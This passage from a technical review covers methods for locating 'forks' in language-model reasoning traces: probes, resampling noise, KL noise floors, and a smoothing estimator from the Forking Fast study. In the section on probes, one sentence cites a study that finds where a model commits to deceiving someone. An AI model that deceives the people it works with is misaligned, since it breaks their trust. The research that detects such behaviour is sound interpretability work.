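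Predicting an answer is easier than finding where it was decided. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence and looked for the largest rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Probes trained to recognize when the answer had settled identified the exact sentence in only 0% to 27% of traces, depending on the model and task. The paper reports that the probes usually fired within two sentences, but this is hard to reconcile with its median delays, which reach 47% of the trace. The probes' labels come from forced answers, which miss plans such as sentence 13, so even a perfect probe would find where the model can state its answer, which may not be where the fork was.

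Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used resampling as the standard instead. In wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, they looked for the step after which the estimated success rate stayed at or below 10%. They compared probes with a rule that always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. On 2,289 held-out traces by Qwen3-4B, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. For Qwen3-8B, the only type of probe they tested did worse than the rule every time.

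This is the most direct evidence against using probes to find forks, though it isn't conclusive. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per prefix, and the team suspects that noise in the labels hid some real signal. An average of five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. The target is also closer to Lin and colleagues' critical token than to a fork, since the chance of success was usually already low just before it. But each step had at least 400 tokens, so the probes did poorly even at a much coarser task than finding a single token.

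### What a probe needs

Computing entropy requires only next-token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. Bigelow and colleagues could therefore map GPT-3.5 without its weights. A probe needs hidden states, so outsiders can use one only on models with public weights. It also has to be trained, and a probe trained for one model won't generally work on another.

Zur and colleagues needed full outcome distributions for training, which took about a million tokens per text. Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe trained only on whether each trace ended correctly would, with unlimited data, learn the average chance of success for each hidden state. Boppana and colleagues likewise trained on one final answer per trace. This avoids resampling during training, but checking whether the probe's jumps are forks still requires it. Such a check would need labels like those in *The Point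 of No Return* (2026), which generates 50 continuations from each sentence boundary and looks for shifts of more than 30 points to find where a model commits to deceiving someone.

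## Sampling noise and the cost of a map, 2026

Researchers can judge a probe or an entropy filter only by comparing it with a resampled map, and the map contains errors too. Each share in it comes from a limited number of continuations and would come out slightly differently if the model generated them again. For an outcome with a true share *p* and *n* continuations, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The margins are widest for a share near 50%:

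| Continuations per prefix | 95% margin for one share | 95% margin for the difference between two prefixes | Average total variation distance from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 31 points | 0.13 |
| 30 | 18 points | 25 points | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points | 0.06 |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points | 0.02 |

Detecting a fork means comparing two estimates, so the third column matters more than the second. With 30 continuations per prefix, the estimates for two prefixes with identical distributions will differ by 0.10 on average, which is the lowest of the fork thresholds in *Forking Fast*. Halving a margin takes four times as many continuations. Shares far from 50% need fewer. For example, a margin of 10 points takes 96 continuations when the share is 50% and 35 when it is 90%.

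Sampling noise is a bigger problem when a map covers many positions. On a flat curve, a test with a 5% false positive rate at each of 4,208 tokens would flag about 210 of them. The largest jumps are also the most likely to be exaggerated by noise. Among 1,000 prefixes with a true share of 50%, the highest estimate from 30 continuations each will be close to 80%. Anyone who selects a fork because it has the largest jump on the map should therefore measure it again with new continuations.

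*It's the Problem, Not the Path* uses very small samples to look for the point where at least three of four continuations succeed. A point with a true success rate of only 50% passes this test 31% of the time. If the last point tested passes, the study therefore adds four more continuations and requires six successes in all eight, which lowers that chance to 14%. This second round confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one model and rejected the only candidate for the other.

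### The noise floor of importance scores

KL divergence is never negative, so noise in it doesn't average out to zero. Suppose two samples of *n* and *m* continuations come from the same distribution over *K* outcomes. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the sum of (p̂_k − q̂_k)²/p_k, where p̂_k and q̂_k are the two estimates of the true share p_k. The average squared difference is p_k(1 − p_k)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), so the expected divergence is

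E[D_KL] ≈ ½ (*K* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) nats

With two outcomes and 100 continuations in each sample, the noise floor is 0.01 nats. A real shift from 50% to 57% would give about the same value. With four outcomes, the floor is 0.03 nats.

Counterfactual importance has a higher floor because its filter leaves fewer continuations in one of the samples. The floor for two outcomes is 0.015 nats if 50 of 100 continuations remain and 0.055 if 10 remain. So two sentences with no effect can get quite different scores just because the model rewords one of them more freely.

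Bogdan and colleagues use a formula that doesn't subtract this floor, and Macar and colleagues use the same one. Both teams compare averages over many sentences, which removes most of the random variation but not the floor. Subtracting it would require no new continuations. One could mix the two samples, split the mixture at random into groups of the original sizes, and recompute the divergence. The average divergence over many such splits is the floor, and the share of splits with a divergence at least as high as the real data's shows how easily chance could have produced the result.

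Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, account for sampling noise. They split solutions by Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters into paragraph-long steps, generated 50 continuations from each, and recorded the share that reached the same final answer as the original. Testing each step separately gave many false positives, and the standard correction missed more real changes as the solutions got longer. They therefore fitted a change point model to the whole curve of shares, set to find a false change in only 2% of flat curves. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the share changes there by more than ten percentage points.

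In one geometry solution, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change when it writes that it may have misread the problem setup, but rises from about 52% to 94% when it later writes that the error may be in "the coordinate assignment for point A". That rise is more than five standard errors, so sampling noise can't explain it.

The method assumes that the curve is flat between changes. If the share instead climbs by two points per step from 30% to 70%, the best fit may be one flat stretch near 40% and another near 60%, which attributes a 20-point jump to a single step. Du and colleagues checked for trends within the fitted stretches, which should catch the worst cases.

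### What a full map takes

The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. Suppose that each position has one branch and that a continuation is on average half as long as the trace, or 2,104 tokens. The model then has to generate

- 4,208 × 30 × 2,104 ≈ 266 million tokens for 30 continuations at every token
- 144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens for 100 continuations at every sentence.

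Our earlier figures of 800 million and 60 million also included the prefix that the model processes before each continuation, and we assumed 1.5 candidates per position for the first. Software can store and reuse the computation for a prefix, so the number of generated tokens is often a better measure of the compute required.

At the price Bigelow and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5 in 2024, about $2 per million tokens, the token-by-token map would cost $530, slightly more than their whole study of seven tasks. Its margin of error would still be 18 points at each position. Reducing that to three points for one trace would take 1,000 continuations per token, or 8.9 billion generated tokens.

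### 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions

In August 2026, Bigelow and colleagues published *Forking Fast*, a study of how much of this sampling is necessary. Silico, an autonomous AI agent from the company Goodfire, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

The study runs two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from tinyMMLU, a small selection from MMLU. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes short explanations, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model. The sampling follows the 2024 pipeline, and the possible outcomes are the answers A to D and "Other".

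As a reference, the team generated 200 continuations per candidate, at every token for Llama and every sentence for DeepSeek. This took 1.77 billion tokens in total. By the calculation above, mapping a single 4,208-token trace at every token with 200 continuations would take the same amount. The study could cover 100 questions only because the texts were short, with continuations limited to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek.

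For two questions, the team generated 1,000 continuations per candidate, divided them into separate samples of equal size, and measured the total variation distance between the samples. If the samples differ only by chance, this distance should fall in proportion to 1/√S, where *S* is the number of continuations, which gives a straight line with a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.490.

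For the full dataset, the main text and the appendix give different slopes:

| Model | Slope in the main text | Slope in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | −0.4757 | −0.4767 |
| DeepSeek, every sentence | −0.4838 | −0.4577 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. It matters little in practice, since quadrupling the sample would divide DeepSeek's noise by 1.96 by the first figure and 1.89 by the second. But someone should check which figure is correct.

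### From chaotic to mostly smooth

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues described the changes in GPT-3.5's outcome distribution as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers might suggest. But in the new maps, which use 1,000 continuations per candidate, the curves are flat or drift slowly at almost every position and change sharply only at a few forks. *Forking Fast* concludes that most of the smaller fluctuations come from sampling, not from the model's sensitivity to each token.

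Averaging over neighbouring positions brings small samples closer to the reference, which suggests that the true curve changes gradually from token to token. If it changed sharply, averaging would have made the estimates worse. The slope of −0.5 doesn't establish that the curve is gradual, because continuations from a single prefix are independent draws from one distribution. Their noise falls as 1/√S even if the next prefix has a completely different distribution.

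Some of the smoothness also arises because about half the tokens in the traces that Wang and colleagues studied were nearly certain, and the curve has to be almost flat at such tokens. The new finding is that even at the remaining tokens, where more than one option is plausible, the choice usually makes little difference.

The revision is therefore partial. The 2024 maps used 30 continuations per candidate, few enough for jumps of 10 or 20 points to occur by chance, and the extra weighting discussed earlier may have added more. Large, lasting changes such as the one at "Mia" are much harder to attribute to noise. Nobody has repeated the GPT-3.5 maps with larger samples, so we can't tell how many of the 2024 change points would reappear.

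The probability of an answer can also change substantially over the smooth stretches between forks. Du and colleagues studied cases where Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and gave a wrong answer. In 59% of them, the probability of that answer rose gradually, while in 24%, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. Without the long reasoning, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones. In reasoning models, gradual change may decide more answers than forks do, which fits the gradual effect of misleading hints in *Thought Branches*.

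### How the estimator works

If neighbouring positions have nearly the same distribution, continuations sampled at one can improve the estimate at another. The estimator in *Forking Fast* pools these continuations in three stages.

**Dividing the text.** A change point algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time) divides the base path into segments. It minimizes the total cost of the segments plus a fixed penalty for each change point. The cost of a segment measures how badly a single answer distribution fits all its continuations:

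cost = −Σ_k c_k ln(c_k / n)

Here c_k is the number of continuations in the segment that end in answer *k*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a text has ten positions with 20 continuations each, and the answer 21 has a share of 30% at the first five positions and 70% at the last five. As one segment, the text has 200 continuations with an overall share of 50%, and the cost is 138.6. As two segments of 100 continuations, it has a cost of 61.1 per segment, or 122.2 in total. Dividing the text lowers the cost by 16.4, so PELT divides it if the penalty is less than 16.4. The algorithm finds the best of all possible divisions and stays fast by discarding positions that can no longer be the last change point in the best solution.

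For each position, the estimator pools answer counts from the whole segment, using Gaussian weights that decrease with distance. The pooled counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible answer shares, and the estimate is its mean. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of three tokens, pooling in the middle of a long segment gives about the same precision as combining 11 positions equally, so 20 continuations per position give the precision of more than 200. Pooling stops at the change points, so it doesn't blur the forks.

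The software chooses the penalty, the width of the bell curve and the type of cost function by cross-validation. With 20 continuations per position, it divides them into five groups of four, fits the model to 16, and checks how well the model predicts the other four. It repeats this with each group held out in turn and keeps the settings that give the best predictions.

The bell curve weights continuations by their distance in tokens. Distance in log-probability, which pivotal token search uses to place its cuts, might work better. A run of 20 near-certain tokens can't change the distribution much, so continuations from all of them could be pooled at almost full weight, while a single uncertain token is a good reason to pool less.

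The team also found a bug in *ruptures*, a widely used library for change point detection. If a user supplies a custom cost function in the wrong format, the library silently uses squared error instead. It still returns change points, but it may find a very different number of segments for the same penalty.

### What smoothing saves

The savings depend on how many continuations there are to begin with. The table shows how many times more unsmoothed continuations it would take to reach the same accuracy:

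| Continuations per candidate | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With 100 continuations, there is little noise left to remove. The first column can't be exact, because it implies that 30 smoothed continuations are equivalent to 219 ordinary ones but 100 are equivalent to only 160, and adding data shouldn't lower that number. The reference is itself noisy, with only 200 continuations per candidate, so comparisons near that number are probably unreliable.

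Testing fewer positions also saves tokens. Without smoothing, 80 continuations at every fourth token gave more accurate curves than the same budget spent on 20 at every token, because little changes between the tested positions. With smoothing, the two designs are about equally accurate, since pooling already combines neighbouring positions. Bigelow and colleagues report that smoothing and testing fewer positions together cut the budget "by 1/8" with a small increase in error. They probably mean *to* an eighth, because their examples use 15 continuations at every fourth token, an eighth of the budget for 30 at every token.

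For the 4,208-token trace, again with one branch per position, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Prefixes | Continuations at each | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference quality | 4,208 | 200 | 1,770 million |
| Every token | 4,208 | 30 | 266 million |
| Every fourth token, smoothed | 1,052 | 15 | 33 million |
| Every sentence | 144 | 100 | 30 million |

A smoothed map of every fourth token would thus take about as many tokens as a sentence map with 100 continuations. It would show where within a sentence the outcome changes, which seems a good reason to prefer it. But sentence maps let researchers filter the replacements by meaning.

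### Where smoothing fails

Averages over a whole text mostly reflect the flat stretches, so the team measured the error within ten tokens of each fork. With 30 continuations, the error was 0.067 when they tested every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. It stayed near 0.16 at wider spacings because the map misses the fork entirely.

Smoothing reduced the error around forks when the threshold was 0.10. At a threshold of 0.15, which 35 questions reached, smoothing showed no benefit in a preregistered test. At 0.20, with 21 questions, the smoothed data were slightly worse than the raw data.

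Some of the benefit at 0.10 may come from false forks, which are jumps caused by sampling noise. With 200 continuations, two estimates of the same 50% share differ by ten points or more about one time in twenty, so a text with hundreds of tokens could contain several false forks of this size. The true share is flat around a false fork, and smoothing works best where the share is flat. At 0.20, false forks should be very rare. Token probabilities can identify some false forks without more sampling, because a ten-point jump at a token with a probability above 90% has to be noise.

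Smoothing also helps less when forks are large. A 40-point jump is visible in the raw data, and if PELT places it one token early or late, the estimate for that token is off by 40 points.

The team removed parts of the estimator to see which ones matter:

| Change to the estimator | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change points, only pooling | Keeps 93–96% of the overall gain, but error near forks rises by 0.011 (Llama, threshold 0.15) and 0.009 (DeepSeek, threshold 0.10) |
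| Fixed settings instead of cross-validation | Error near forks rises by 0.013 (Llama, threshold 0.15) |
| Flat segments instead of the bell curve | Overall error rises by 0.002 (Llama) |
| Squared error as the cost in PELT | Overall error rises by at most 0.001 |

Simple averaging would be nearly as good as using change points for estimating the overall curve, but the change points matter for finding forks. In one DeepSeek text, the error was 0.272 without them and 0.009 with them.

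That text also shows a problem with the outcomes themselves, because its fork is a point where the continuations stop producing an answer. The paper doesn't explain why they stop, but a reasoning model may reach the limit of 1,536 tokens per continuation before it answers. The share of "Other" would then depend on how much reasoning is left, as well as on which answer the model is most likely to give. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes this effect in the 3-billion-parameter model Ministral-3. With a limit of 1,024 tokens of further reasoning, the model seemed to have breakthroughs in the middle of its traces. With a limit of 4,096, it solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens. Counting unfinished continuations separately from other failures would reveal such cases.

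The estimator's 90% credible intervals are also too narrow. On the questions used to develop it, they contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the team recommends using the estimates without them. The intervals are probably too narrow because they are computed as if all pooled continuations came from the same distribution and every change point were in the right place. Redrawing the continuations at random and rerunning all three stages many times would give a more realistic range, though it still wouldn't account for drift within a segment.

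Pooling lets us use fewer continuations to find where the text changed course, but it helps much less in finding where the text could have done so. It works along the base path, where each prefix extends the one before. In our first worked example, the base path went through "plus", so the continuations after "times" have no such neighbours. With 30 continuations, the gap between 73% and 13% is still obvious, but with five it often wouldn't be, and smoothing can't help.

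Finally, both models are small and all the questions are multiple-choice, so longer traces, open-ended outcomes and larger models remain untested.

### Choosing where to sample next

A fixed grid uses most of its continuations on stretches of text where the outcome distribution barely changes. Bigelow and colleagues suggest choosing positions by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative measurement given the data so far. They haven't tried it, and no published study appears to have built such a method for mapping a text.

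The informal experiment *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* first tested every hundredth token, then every token in the traces that looked interesting. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests positions spaced more widely as the trace goes on, then uses bisection to locate where the success rate crosses a threshold. It also samples extra continuations in unclear cases. Of 148 cases with one to three successes in four attempts, 55 had between three and five successes after eight. Intermediate success rates are therefore common, which is a problem for any binary search that assumes a prefix leads either to success or to failure.

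We estimate that combining these ideas would work well for the 4,208-token trace. Testing every sixteenth token with 30 continuations takes 263 prefixes. Suppose five jumps of about 40 points stand out after smoothing. Bisection needs four more prefixes to find the token responsible for each jump, and 30 continuations per prefix are enough to distinguish 30% from 70%. Sampling 100 new continuations on each side of the token would then confirm the jump. The total is about 9,500 continuations and 20 million generated tokens, a thirteenth of what 30 continuations at every token would require. This search would miss any dip that begins and ends within 16 tokens, along with the forks that the base path avoids.

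Most work on adaptive sampling is for reinforcement learning, which aims to improve the model rather than explain a text. *TRACE* (2026) first samples complete runs, then treats every prefix in them as a possible starting point for more continuations. An allocation rule decides how many continuations each prefix gets, which can be zero. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compares ways to distribute four extra continuations per run when training a programming agent. Training with one continuation at each of four positions led to a success rate of 36.2% on 500 tasks, compared with 35.8% for two at each of two positions and 35.0% for four at a single position. These results don't show which design is best, because each had only one training run and the margin of error is about four points.

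*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) comes closest to a test of adaptive mapping. It builds a reference curve for each trace by generating 16 continuations at each of up to 128 line breaks. Each selection method then picks ten of those line breaks, and the test is how well straight lines between the ten points reconstruct the whole curve. The new method that needs the least compute interrupts the model at each line break with "So the final answer is", compares the next-token distributions, and picks the places where this forced answer changes most. Two other new methods use the model's hidden states.

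The table shows the reconstruction error, summed over a trace and averaged over four models:

| How the ten positions are chosen | AIME 2025–2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 4.16 | 6.12 |
| Highest entropy | 4.10 | 6.04 |
| Largest change in the forced answer | 4.07 | 5.99 |
| Best method using hidden states | 4.00 | 5.91 |
| Best possible choice | 2.87 | 4.50 |

The best hidden-state methods close 12% to 13% of the gap between even spacing and the best possible choice, the forced answers close 7% to 8%, and entropy closes about 5%, so by this measure none of them is much better than even spacing.

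The comparison may be too harsh on the selection methods because the reference is noisy. With 16 continuations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. No method can predict those random errors, but the "best possible choice" uses the finished reference curve, so it can fit them. A reference with 100 continuations would show more clearly how much the selection methods help.

### Larger models

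The same study contains some of the largest maps of open models so far, made with Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. In one OLMo trace on an AIME problem, the success rate changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight of 128 line breaks, then settled at 100%. The ten positions chosen by forced answers captured 3.6 times as much of this movement as the ten chosen by entropy, six of which came after the rate had settled. The advantage of forced answers was unusually large in this trace, since the average differences were small. Some of the eight changes could also be noise, because two samples of 16 continuations with the same true success rate of 50% differ by at least 25 points about one time in five.

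That trace is about 67,000 characters long, or perhaps 17,000 tokens. Mapping it with 16 continuations at each of 128 line breaks required generating roughly 17 million tokens. Thirty continuations at every token would require more than 4 billion. Most researchers don't have the compute for a complete token-by-token map of traces this long, so the forks they can find depend largely on which positions they test.
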